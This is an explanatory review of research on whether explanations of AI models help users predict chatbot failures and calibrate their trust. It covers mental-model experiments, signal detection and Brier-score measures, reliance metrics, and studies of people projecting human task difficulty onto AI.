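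An explanation of how the model was trained is more useful for telling risky questions from safe ones, which an average over 42 topics cannot do. To predict a particular failure, a user needs a rough idea of which facts are rare and of what this model does when it lacks one. Users can learn which facts are rare from an explanation, but they have to learn how the model handles missing facts from a record of its performance or from experience with it.

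### Whether knowing how a device works helps people

McCoy and Kalai are specialists who derived predictions from their own theories. In *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device* (1983), the psychologists Kieras and Bovair tested whether ordinary people can do something similar with a simple machine. They taught 40 people to make a light flash on a panel of switches, buttons and lights. Participants learned ten procedures, eight of which dealt with malfunctions. Half learned the steps by rote. The other half first studied a diagram that presented the panel as the controls of a weapon on the starship *Enterprise*, with power flowing through a booster into two accumulators, either of which could fire the weapon.

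People who had studied the diagram took an average of 194 seconds to learn a procedure, compared with 270 for the others. In tests over the following week, they used a correct procedure 80 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the others. But they spent about 19 minutes learning the diagram and saved only about 13 minutes on the procedures.

In a second experiment, ten people had to work out the procedures themselves. When the panel malfunctioned, those with the diagram needed 8.8 actions on average, and those without it needed 16.9. With no mechanism to explain the malfunction, three of the five people without the diagram looked to the experimenters' intentions instead and began to suspect a trick. One said, "You guys are changing the rules."

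Knowing the mechanism from the diagram also led people to predict failures that would not have happened. In the first experiment, 28 per cent of the diagram group's errors consisted of not pressing the firing button because they had wrongly concluded that the device could not work, compared with 5 per cent of the rote group's errors. The diagram group made fewer errors overall, but it still made about 49 of this kind, against about 15 in the rote group.

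*A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model* (Kieras, 1984) then tested which part of the explanation had helped. Some of the 30 participants learned which controls were connected to which components. Others read about the weapon's purpose and its imaginary physics, including matter, antimatter and energy storage. Learning the connections cut the average number of actions from 21.0 to 6.3. Reading about the purpose and physics made no significant difference, but only ten people went without the connections, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

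"It learned to predict the next word" is similar to the antimatter story, because it describes what drives the system but does little to help users with their question. "It is unreliable on facts that few people have written about" is closer to the wiring diagram, because users can at least estimate how much anyone has written about a dissertation. The comparison is limited because Kieras and Bovair's panel had a handful of components with fixed connections, so participants could deduce the right answer. Participants also operated and diagnosed a device, and nobody measured whether their trust matched its reliability.

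With language models, even a correct fact about the mechanism can lead users to the wrong prediction. Models process text in chunks called tokens, and DeepSeek's models divide the word DEEPSEEK into D, EEP, SEE and K. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds the word contains, and this division seems to explain why. A user who heard this explanation might well expect models to be bad at spelling. But McCoy's group asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to spell 1,000 single-token words, and both got more than 99 per cent right. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 also works with tokens, yet it counts letters reliably by first spelling out the word.

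### The illusion of explanatory depth

People are poor judges of whether they have understood a mechanism. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described an "illusion of explanatory depth". *Understanding, fast and shallow* summarises their method. Participants rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as zips and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell. People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta.

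One reason may be that people confuse knowing what a thing does with knowing how it works. Zemla and Corral (2024), in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, asked 329 students how well they understood 41 devices, including staplers and air fryers. Students who saw a picture of each device with its parts exposed gave an average rating of 4.22 out of 7, compared with 5.37 for those who saw the device whole. The difference appeared for every device except a spray bottle. Zemla and Corral also describe a study in which explaining how a political policy works reduced people's confidence that they understood it, but listing reasons for the policy did not.

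By analogy, someone who uses a chatbot every day may feel that they know how it works, and a purpose-based explanation may leave that feeling intact. A causal explanation might correct it by showing them how much they don't know, but it could also strengthen that feeling. Zemla and Corral cite research in which people rated their understanding of a neuroscience finding higher when it came with brain images than with a bar graph of the same information. Descriptions of circuits and training data might affect users in a similar way. All these studies measured how well people felt they understood something, so they don't show which kind of explanation would improve predictions about an AI.

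### Explanations that go out of date

The familiar belief that an AI can't do hard mathematics because it only predicts the next word would have helped a user make some good predictions in 2023, but by 2026 it was badly misleading. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 33 per cent when asked to multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. It scored zero when researchers asked it to multiply by 7/5 and add 31 instead. In 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released that year, presented two new results on the gaps between prime numbers, a subject professional mathematicians research.

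In the meantime, developers had begun training models extensively on reasoning as well as on predicting text. But the argument was weak even in 2023. Next-word prediction describes what a model must output, and sets no obvious limit on the calculations it can do to produce that output. Kalai and colleagues observe that human speakers also produce one word at a time. Their own explanation of invented facts would apply to any model trained to match the patterns of language, whether or not it predicts the next word. An experimenter who gave users "it predicts the next word" as the causal explanation would therefore leave out the part of the theory that predicts errors.

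Researchers' lists of causes can mislead in a similar way. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, link failures to next-word training, how networks distribute attention across a text, human biases in the training data and feedback from biased human raters. Much of their evidence comes from older models. They note, for instance, that GPT-3 largely failed tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs, whereas o1-mini could pass many of the standard ones, although small changes to a question could still make it fail. With so many causes to choose from, a failure is easy to explain afterwards, but a user who expected one wherever a cause might apply would predict far too many.

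Performance information goes out of date too. According to Artificial Analysis' announcement of its *AA-Omniscience* benchmark in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to invent an answer than to give a correct one. By October 2026 the company had to remove questions that had become too easy. But a score normally comes with a model name and a date, so a user can see that it is old. The explanation "it predicts the next word" has no date, and it remains partly true because developers still start with that kind of training. A user who learned it in 2023 has no obvious reason to stop relying on it, and may keep rejecting correct answers.

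## Measuring failure prediction and calibrated trust

A user who rejects most of a chatbot's answers because of an outdated explanation will also avoid most of its mistakes. To test an explanation fairly, researchers have to find out whether it made people better at telling which answers are wrong or just more likely to doubt every answer.

The percentage of correct predictions does not, on its own, measure how well users can tell where a system will fail. Suppose a chatbot answers 70 per cent of questions correctly, and participants predict before each answer whether it will be correct. A participant who always predicts success, without reading the questions, scores 70 per cent. Another who foresees half the failures can easily score lower, because she will also doubt some correct answers.

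### Hits, false alarms and discrimination

Psychologists deal with this problem using signal detection theory, which applies whenever people have to tell two kinds of things apart, such as lies and truths. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain how to use it. For failure prediction, it starts from two rates:

- The hit rate, H, is the share of the system's failures that the user predicted.
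- The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of its successes that the user wrongly expected to be failures.

The theory assumes that each question arouses some amount of doubt in the user, and that questions the system will fail arouse more doubt on average. The user predicts failure when her doubt passes a certain threshold. Two numbers then describe her predictions:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

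The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.16) is about −1. Discrimination, d′, measures how much more doubt failures arouse, on average, than successes do. It is 0 for a user who cannot tell failures from successes. The criterion, c, is the position of her threshold for predicting failure. A positive c means she is reluctant to predict failure, and the lower c is, the more readily she predicts it.

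Suppose a participant makes predictions about 200 questions, of which the chatbot gets 140 right and 60 wrong. She then reads an explanation and makes predictions about 200 similar questions.

| | Before the explanation | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Failures predicted, out of 60 | 18 (H = 0.30) | 30 (H = 0.50) |
| Successes doubted, out of 140 | 14 (F = 0.10) | 35 (F = 0.25) |
| Correct predictions | 72% | 67.5% |
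| Discrimination, d′ | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Criterion, c | 0.90 | 0.34 |

Before the explanation, z(H) is −0.52 and z(F) is −1.28, which gives a d′ of 0.76. Afterwards they are 0 and −0.67, which gives a d′ of 0.67. She predicts 12 more failures than before, but only because she has become warier. Given one question the chatbot will fail and one it will get right, she would pick out the failure about 70 per cent of the time before the explanation and 68 per cent afterwards. A drop this small in one person could easily be chance, but there is no sign of improvement. If she had predicted 30 failures while still doubting only 14 successes, her d′ would have risen to 1.28.

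Becoming warier can still be worthwhile. She catches 12 more mistakes but also doubts 21 more correct answers, so she gains if missing a mistake is more than 1.75 times as harmful to her as doubting a correct answer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which applies the same theory to people who take advice from an AI, also finds that the best threshold varies with the circumstances. Leaning towards acceptance helps when the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt when it is less accurate. But a one-line warning that the chatbot is often wrong could also make a user warier, whereas an explanation that helps her work out which answers are wrong should raise d′.

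The distinction has mattered in quality control, where inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, this is usually because their threshold for calling an item faulty changes, and remedies for that would fail if the inspectors had instead become worse at seeing faults.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a similar shift in people using AI. They asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a group of words on a given theme. Some worked alone, and others received recommendations from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. The recommendations had no significant overall effect on d′ or accuracy, but they lowered c by 0.19, so people needed less evidence to say that the theme was there. When the recommendations came with explanations and cues about uncertainty, c was 0.34 lower than for people working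 alone. A hit in this study meant finding a real theme, so the results show how people judged the puzzles, not how well they could foresee the AI's errors. Each person did only ten training puzzles and ten test puzzles, so the study could have missed a modest change in d′.

d′ can mislead when participants make few predictions. If a user never predicts failure, H and F are both 0, and z is infinite for each. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of failures, and to do the same for false alarms and successes. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) used this correction when measuring how well people told AI teammates from human ones. However, the correction can bias d′ when the numbers of failures and successes differ. If a chatbot fails 6 of 20 questions, a user who never predicts failure has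 corrected rates of 0.5/7 and 0.5/15, which give a d′ of 0.37 even though the user has shown no discrimination. Using equal numbers of failures and successes removes this error.

d′ also relies on the assumption that users' doubt follows a bell curve with the same spread for failures as for successes. If it doesn't, d′ can change when only a user's threshold for predicting failure has moved. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that researchers need graded ratings to check this assumption, because yes-or-no predictions are not enough.

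### Predictions stated as probabilities

One kind of graded rating is a probability. Instead of saying yes or no, the participant might say that the chatbot has a 30 per cent chance of failing a question. Researchers usually mark such predictions with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the average of:

(p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability of failure, and o is 1 if the system fails and 0 if it succeeds. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

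The score combines two abilities. Calibration means that stated probabilities match what happens. Of all the questions to which a calibrated user gives a 30 per cent chance of failure, the system fails about 30 per cent. Resolution is the extent to which the user sorts questions into groups with different failure rates. Another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, showed in 1973 how they combine:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + f(1 − f)

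In the last term, f is the system's overall failure rate, which the user cannot affect.

A hypothetical chatbot fails 24 of 40 questions on obscure facts and 6 of 60 on familiar ones, or 30 of 100 overall. Four users might judge it as follows.

| User | Stated chance of failure, obscure | Stated chance of failure, familiar | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
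| Trusts everything | 0% | 0% | 0.09 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Knows only the average | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Sorts the questions but is too wary | 90% | 40% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Sorts the questions and is calibrated | 60% | 10% | 0 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

The first user could improve from 0.30 to 0.21 just by reading that the chatbot is wrong 30 per cent of the time. The third user scores worse than the second, even though she knows which questions are risky and the second does not. She needs only the chatbot's error rate for each kind of question. The second user needs to learn what makes a question risky, which a good explanation might teach her. An experimenter who reported only the Brier score would miss these differences.

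### Switching to good advice and resisting bad advice

Many experiments measure what people do with an AI's advice rather than what they predict about it. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposed two measures for such experiments. Each participant answers a question, sees the AI's answer and then gives a final answer.

- Relative AI reliance covers the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share of them in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
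- Relative self-reliance covers the cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share of them in which the person kept their own answer.

Without a person's first answer, researchers could not tell whether someone who agreed with the AI had followed it or reached the same answer alone. Both measures therefore leave out all cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start.

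Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They chose the 16 reviews so that the AI was right about exactly half. One group saw only the AI's verdicts, and the other also saw highlighting on the words that had most influenced each verdict. Relative AI reliance was 30 per cent without the highlighting and 39 per cent with it. Relative self-reliance was 72 per cent without it and 69 per cent with it, but this difference was not significant. The researchers concluded that the explanations had not simply made people follow more advice, because that would also have significantly reduced self-reliance.

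Without explanations, people switched to the AI's answer 30 per cent of the time when it was right and 28 per cent of the time when it was wrong. They could hardly tell good advice from bad, and their self-reliance of 72 per cent when the AI was wrong mostly reflects a habit of sticking to first answers. With explanations, they switched 39 per cent of the time when the AI was right and 31 per cent when it was wrong. This is more promising, but the researchers tested the change in each rate separately, so their tests do not show whether the gap between the two rates grew by more than chance.

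The two measures can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people given explanations with examples had higher relative AI reliance than people given explanations that listed only the features behind the advice, but lower relative self-reliance than people given no explanation. This pattern is consistent with examples making people more willing to switch to the AI's advice regardless of its quality.

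A score that combines responses to correct and incorrect advice can rise even if people get no better at telling the two apart. If an AI is right more often than it is wrong, people will make more good decisions overall just by following more of its advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised "appropriate reliance" by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. However, their effect on how often people followed advice did not differ detectably between correct and incorrect advice, and the researchers warn against reading the gain as evidence that people had learned to distinguish them.

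Both of Schemmer's measures require the user to have her own answer. A person who asks a chatbot for the title of an unfamiliar dissertation usually has none, so she has no answer to switch from or keep. Researchers can instead ask her to predict whether the chatbot will fail, or let her choose between using its answer and looking the title up.

### Relying too much or on the wrong answers

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) measure how much people lose through poor reliance and divide the loss into two parts. One comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The other, discrimination loss, comes from following it on the wrong questions. They calculate both by comparing the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and knows how likely the AI and the person each are to be right.

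Suppose a user and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, so exactly one of them is right each time. On 50 questions about law the AI is right 45 times, and on 50 about local history it is right 15 times. Four scores matter:

- An ideal decision-maker follows the AI on law and the user on local history, and gets 45 + 35 = 80 right. Call this R.
- Someone who has to choose one adviser for everything should choose the AI, and gets 60 right. Call this R₀.
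- The user has heard that the AI is right 60 per cent of the time, so she follows it on 60 questions, 30 from each subject, chosen at random. On average she gets 52 right. Call this B.
- An ideal decision-maker who also had to follow the AI on exactly 60 questions would choose all 50 on law and 10 on local history, and get 76 right. Call this Rm.

The two losses, as shares of what the ideal decision-maker gains by choosing question by question, are:

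reliance loss = (R − Rm) / (R − R₀) = (80 − 76) / 20 = 0.2

discrimination loss = (Rm − B) / (R − R₀) = (76 − 52) / 20 = 1.2

The user follows the AI on the same share of questions as it answers correctly, yet she does worse than if she had followed it every time. Nearly all of her loss comes from following it on the wrong questions.

Guo and colleagues found the same pattern in data from an experiment that Bansal and colleagues published in 2021. People answered questions from the American law school admission test with help from an AI of similar ability. Explanations did not improve the results, and Bansal's team suspected that the explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this caused very little of the loss in performance. Most of the loss came from accepting the AI's advice on the wrong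 questions, and explanations did not significantly reduce that loss. They suggest designing explanations to help users tell where an AI will succeed or fail, instead of trying to adjust how much users trust it overall.

Researchers using this method have to estimate the ideal score when every question is a different text, because they cannot observe how often the AI is right on each one. The main analysis used an estimate that is too high, which makes people's losses look larger, but a more cautious estimate led to the same conclusions. Discrimination loss can also arise because people misjudge their own chances of being right, so a large loss does not prove that they are bad at predicting the AI's failures.

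### What questionnaires and agreement can show

Questionnaires are the easiest way to measure trust. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. Twenty also asked for subjective ratings, such as how much participants trusted the system or how useful they found it. Raees and Papangelis conclude that these ratings record people's impressions but do not necessarily show whether people rely on the AI when they should.

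Calibrated trust is hard to measure partly because trust ratings and system accuracy use different scales. Nobody can say whether a trust rating of 5 out of 7 is too high for a chatbot that is right 70 per cent of the time. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) surveyed 96 studies that tried to match people's trust to a system's abilities. The most common method was to check whether people gave higher trust ratings to a more reliable system than to a less reliable one. This can show that people noticed the difference, but they might still trust both systems too much.

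Trust ratings also predict behaviour only weakly. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported more trust followed the AI's recommendations more often, but the ratings accounted for only 18 per cent of this variation. In Schemmer's experiment, average trust was almost the same with and without explanations (4.40 and 4.45 out of 7), but the share of mistakes that participants corrected after receiving correct advice differed by nine percentage points.

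Many questionnaires also mix different kinds of trust. One of Schemmer's four items was "I trust the AI to keep my best interests in mind", and another was about whether the AI could provide reliable support. A purpose-based explanation such as "it wants to help you" might raise the first rating without affecting the second, and averaging the ratings would hide this. Wischnewski and colleagues found that few researchers analyse trust in a system's performance, process and purpose separately, even when their questionnaires cover all three. Those who did found that the same treatment could affect the three kinds of trust differently. Questionnaires are still the natural way to find out how people feel about a system, but high ratings of trust or predictability don't show that people judge the system well.

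Counting how often people agree with the AI avoids the need for self-reports, but much of the agreement may have nothing to do with reliance. If a person and an AI each get 70 per cent of yes-or-no questions right, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 58 per cent of the questions without seeing each other's answers (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Some researchers instead count how often people change their answer to match the AI's. This removes the accidental agreement but treats switches to wrong and right answers the same. Even a full record of good and bad switches does not show why people switched, since they may follow a system to save effort, as Wischnewski and colleagues point out.

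All the measures of prediction and reliance require the experimenter to know when the system was wrong. This was easy in most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, because the tasks had fixed answers. Raees and Papangelis note that the output of generative AI often has no single correct version. Before asking people to predict a chatbot's failures, an experimenter has to decide, for example, whether giving the right dissertation title with the wrong year counts as a failure.

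## How expecting human-like behaviour distorts predictions of failure

Most people who use a chatbot have never had anyone explain it to them, but they still expect it to get some things right and others wrong. They seem to base many of these expectations on their experience of other people. Someone who finds algebra harder than addition may expect a chatbot to make more mistakes in algebra too. This is human projection. It does not depend on the intentional method of reasoning from a system's goals, since a user can think of a chatbot as a mindless program and still expect it to do worse at algebra. The predictions users make without an explanation give experimenters a baseline, because an explanation helps only if users predict better with it than without it.

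### Why an easy mistake looks so bad

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) explain the reasoning behind projection with what they call the ability model, which resembles how examiners assess pupils. In this model, each person has one level of ability in a subject, and each problem has one level of difficulty. The chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Failing an easy problem is strong evidence of low ability, because able people rarely do it, and solving a hard problem is strong evidence of high ability.

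Suppose a teacher thinks a new pupil is equally likely to be strong or weak, and gives the pupil one problem to solve. With invented success rates, the teacher should revise that judgement as follows.

| | Strong pupils who solve it | Weak pupils who solve it | Chance the pupil is strong, after a right answer | Chance the pupil is strong, after a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | 98% | 80% | 55% | 9% |
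| Hard problem | 50% | 10% | 83% | 36% |

One easy mistake almost convinces the teacher that the pupil is weak, and the teacher will then expect worse results on every other problem. This is sensible with pupils, but it can mislead when an AI finds different problems hard. Dreyfuss and Raux describe a user's estimate of how hard a problem is for the AI as a mixture:

perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the AI

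The degree of projection, λ, runs from 0 to 1. In Dreyfuss and Raux's model, λ is large when the user has a vague idea of which tasks are hard for the AI and so relies on what they know about people. Dreyfuss and Raux do not call this a bias, because it may be the best an uninformed user can do. An explanation that told users which tasks are hard for the AI might reduce λ, but their experiments did not include one.

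### What people expected of ChatGPT

Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether people project human difficulty onto AI, which required problems whose difficulty for humans did not predict the AI's results. They collected 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems from an international school test, ranging from fourth grade to high school, and measured each one's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. In August 2023 they gave every problem once to ChatGPT 3.5. It solved 82 per cent of them and failed at about the same rate on problems people found easy as on those they found hard.

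Participants then tried some of the problems themselves. For each one, 222 participants stated the percentage chance that a randomly chosen person had solved it, and 911 stated the chance that ChatGPT had. The researchers paid for accurate predictions and never mentioned difficulty. Neither group knew about the other.

| | Predicting a person | Predicting ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Expected success on the easiest problems | about 85% | about 90% |
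| Expected success on the hardest problems | about 30% | about 65% |
| Average expected success | 64% | 80% |
| Rise in actual success when the prediction was 10 points higher | 5.8 points | 0.6 points |

These people had almost no idea which problems ChatGPT would fail. They expected too much of it on easy problems and too little on hard ones. Their average prediction was still within two points of its real score, on the low side, so a researcher who measured only average trust would have called them well calibrated.

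As difficulty rose, expected success fell about half as steeply for ChatGPT as for a person. Participants may have only partly projected human-like behaviour onto ChatGPT, or they may have pictured it as a very good human mathematician. The second explanation would fit with the predictions of the most optimistic tenth of those predicting a person, which fell at nearly the same rate as the predictions for ChatGPT.

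People also have trouble predicting an AI they can watch at work. Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023), in *Human control redressed*, had 119 students play a game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. The students watched the first half to three-quarters of recorded landings by an AI and by a person, and predicted whether each would succeed. The researchers chose the recordings so that the AI and the person each succeeded 60 per cent of the time. People usually steadied the craft above the landing area and then descended. The AI tended to land outside the flags and slide along the ground until it was between them.

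Students who knew whether the AI or the person was flying predicted 54 per cent of the AI's failures and 66 per cent of the person's. They predicted 62 per cent of the AI's successes and 70 per cent of the person's. These averages give a d′, which measures how well the students told failures from successes, of about 0.4 for the AI and 0.9 for the person. The students correctly predicted the outcome of 59 per cent of the AI's landings, slightly less than if they had predicted success every time. Students who did not know who was flying showed a similar gap between the AI and the person, so the label "AI" did not cause it.

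The students wrongly thought they had predicted both equally well. Those who had landed the craft more often in practice were more confident in their predictions but no more accurate. However, most students were so bad at the game that the study provides little evidence about real expertise. Kandul and colleagues did not test projection directly, so the students may have judged the AI's approach by what would have happened to a person who flew that way, or they may have found it unfamiliar.

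### What people conclude from one answer

If people use the ability model, the difficulty of a problem should also affect how much they learn from seeing the AI attempt it. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this by asking participants for a prediction, showing them ChatGPT's result on a different problem and asking for the prediction again. Their estimates imply that expectations rose about 13 points more after a success on a hard problem than after one on an easy problem, and fell about 5 points more after a failure on an easy problem than after one on a hard problem. For this version of ChatGPT, however, failing an easy problem did not predict worse performance than failing a hard one.

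Unlike a mathematics test, chatbot use spans many subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of how people generalise across 79 kinds of task, including law, literature and logic puzzles. Each participant estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer one question correctly, saw its answer to another question and then revised the estimate.

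For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. A right answer about a television comedy, for instance, did not affect their expectations about arithmetic. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people see these as separate abilities and apply the ability model within each. Wrong answers affected people more than right ones. A small language model that the researchers trained on the responses predicted a 46 per cent chance of a changed estimate after a wrong answer and a 32 per cent chance after a right one. The language model also predicted that a right answer to a basic question about colour would hardly affect expectations about advanced chemistry, but that a wrong one would lower them, much as the ability model implies.

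Generalising in this way can make a better model less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not simpler, single-variable calculus. A user might give the first model only arithmetic and get no wrong answers. After seeing the second model solve multivariable problems, the same user might trust it with all mathematics and get a wrong answer to every single-variable problem.

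The researchers looked for this effect in eight real models by comparing the models' answers with what people would expect of them. GPT-4 matched expectations best when mistakes and successes counted equally, but came last when the researchers assumed a cautious user who relies on a model only if at least 99 per cent sure that it is right. The eight scores in the cautious case ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, which weakens this evidence. The expectations also came from the small language model trained on people's responses, since nobody had asked people about these particular answers.

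### When projection changes reliance

Poor predictions do harm only when people act on them, so Dreyfuss and Raux asked participants to choose whether ChatGPT or a person should solve each of two sets of mathematics problems. ChatGPT solved 66 per cent of the problems in each set, while people solved 78 per cent of the easy set and 23 per cent of the hard set. The best policy was therefore to use ChatGPT only for the hard problems.

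In theory, someone who projects completely will end up using ChatGPT for everything or for nothing, so they can never settle on this policy. If ChatGPT beats people on hard problems, the ability model implies that it has more ability and must beat them on easy ones too.

Participants made 60 choices, with feedback after each, and then chose who would solve ten more problems from each set. One group worked with "Morgan", an AI with a human-like logo whose example answers appeared as if someone were typing them. The other group worked with the same AI, called "black box", and the instructions contained no human references.

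| Final choice | Expected number solved, out of 20 | "Morgan" group (59 people) | "Black box" group (58 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for the hard set only (best policy) | 14.4 | 55% | 73% |
| AI for both sets (over-adoption) | 13.2 | 34% | 15% |

The "black box" group did better on both measures, but the evidence is weak. Each group had fewer than 60 people, and the difference in use of the best policy was only just significant (p = 0.046). This was also the second attempt at the experiment. Raux (2024), in *Dynamic AI Adoption under Anthropomorphic Beliefs*, had registered a plan for 150 to 160 people per group and predicted that the "black box" description would reduce over-adoption and increase use of the best policy. In the first sample, of 150 and 159 people, the "black box" group over-adopted less but did not use the best policy more. Dreyfuss and Raux concluded that many participants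 had misjudged which set people found harder. They then repeated the experiment with the smaller groups and labelled the sets "grade school" and "high school".

It is also unclear whether the "black box" group discriminated better or was just warier. By the end, the "Morgan" group expected the AI to solve 71 per cent of the easy problems and 70 per cent of the hard ones, while the "black box" group expected it to solve 61 per cent of the easy problems and 65 per cent of the hard ones. On average, neither group still expected the AI to do much better on easy problems. The clearest remaining difference was that the "Morgan" group rated the AI more highly, almost level with people on the easy set. Two results support the researchers' account. The difference in over-adoption remained after they allowed for participants' initial expectations, and in the first sample, the "black box" group's expectations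 for the two sets were less closely linked.

In this experiment, the researchers changed only how they presented the AI. Neither group learned why it made mistakes, so the result does not show that a causal explanation works better than a purpose-based one. ChatGPT 3.5 is also an old model.

Another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux used Dewey, a real chatbot on a website for parents. Dewey matches each question to a stored answer that staff have checked, so its advice is sound but sometimes answers the wrong question. The 905 participants had young children, were expecting a baby or were trying to conceive. They saw three useful answers from Dewey, followed by two useless ones. For one group, the useless answers were mistakes a person might make, such as advice on where to install a car seat when the user had asked which brand to buy. The other group saw stranger mistakes, such as answering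 the same car seat question with advice on the best brand of baby food. Other parents had rated both kinds equally useless.

Confidence in Dewey's accuracy fell 80 per cent more after the strange mistakes, and trust fell 75 per cent more. When participants could choose a link to either Dewey or a collection of articles, 39 per cent of those who had seen the strange mistakes chose Dewey, compared with 49 per cent of the others. In the next three weeks, about 6 people (1.3 per cent) who had seen the strange mistakes used Dewey, compared with about 15 (3.3 per cent) of the others.

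Dreyfuss and Raux consider this an overreaction, because raters found most of Dewey's answers very useful and a strange mistake is weaker evidence about the overall quality of a matching program than of a person. They are probably right about Dewey's overall quality. But the participants never predicted which questions Dewey would misunderstand, so the experiment shows what damages trust but doesn't test whether projection makes people worse at foreseeing failures. Strange mistakes may even be safer, because a parent can see immediately that advice about baby food does not answer a question about car seats, whereas a more reasonable misunderstanding is easier to miss.

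A more recent experiment did not find the expected effect on reliance. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, earning 50 cents whenever it succeeded.

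People bid 27 cents on average after seeing one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. The average bid was 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 after errors on hard ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance. But in a questionnaire, participants' general expectations of AI fell slightly more after errors on easy diagrams, so projection may have affected their expectations more than their bids.

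Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind a tool that fails in unfamiliar ways if they can see the pattern. A calculator is nothing like a person, for example, but people know what it can do and readily rely on it. The pattern in their experiment was easy to see because the diagrams, which had three to seven boxes, appeared in order of difficulty and all the errors fell at one end of the range. The range was also narrow, so failing on a simple diagram may not have looked much worse than failing on a complex one. If they are right, an explanation could help by making an unfamiliar pattern of errors clear, without making the AI seem more human.

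### Whether 2026 models fail where people do

Expecting an AI to struggle where people do harms predictions only when the problems people find hard are a poor guide to the AI's errors. Even among older models, at least one showed some relationship between the two. On the same 414 problems, how hard people found each problem accounted for 0.2 per cent of the variation in ChatGPT 3.5's results, 0.9 per cent for GPT-4 and 2.3 per cent for Google's Bard.

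Expecting human-like behaviour is a better guide to some newer results. *The Shared Word* (van Noord and Voors, 2026) tested models on 200 Dutch puzzles in which three clues point to different meanings of the same word. Three people attempted each puzzle, and all three failed on 43 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, solved 72.5 per cent of those 43 and 88.8 per cent of all 200, which implies about 93 per cent of the rest. It was therefore about four times as likely to fail on a puzzle that none of the three people had solved as on one that at least one of them had.

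A user who predicted failure on exactly those 43 puzzles would have a d′ of about 1.0, far better than chance. But most of these predictions would be wrong, because the model solved nearly three-quarters of the puzzles. Projection would help this user identify where the risk was higher, but without a record of the model's performance they would greatly overestimate that risk.

Human difficulty was an even closer guide to model difficulty in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025). OpenAI's o4-mini ranked seven kinds of confusing sentence in nearly the same order of difficulty as people did, with a correlation of 0.93, although seven is a small sample. There are exceptions in other areas. *CogToM* (2026) tested models on reasoning about what other people think and feel. Their accuracy mostly matched how often two human experts agreed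 on the answers, but on some tasks the experts always agreed and the models scored below 30 per cent. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) found words in spelling puzzles that over 80 per cent of people spotted and models missed more than 92 per cent of the time. Puzzle difficulty also seemed more similar from one model to another than between models and people. If so, users could learn something about what is hard for language models in general.

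The best current models rarely fail easy tasks on a single attempt. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote questions that most people can answer in a minute or two, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam. They kept only questions that at least one leading model had failed, so their results overstate how often models fail easy tasks in general. Even so, the top five models were right on 96 to 98 per cent of attempts, compared with 91 per cent for people, who tried a sample of the questions. A user who expected these models to answer the questions correctly because people find them easy would usually be right.

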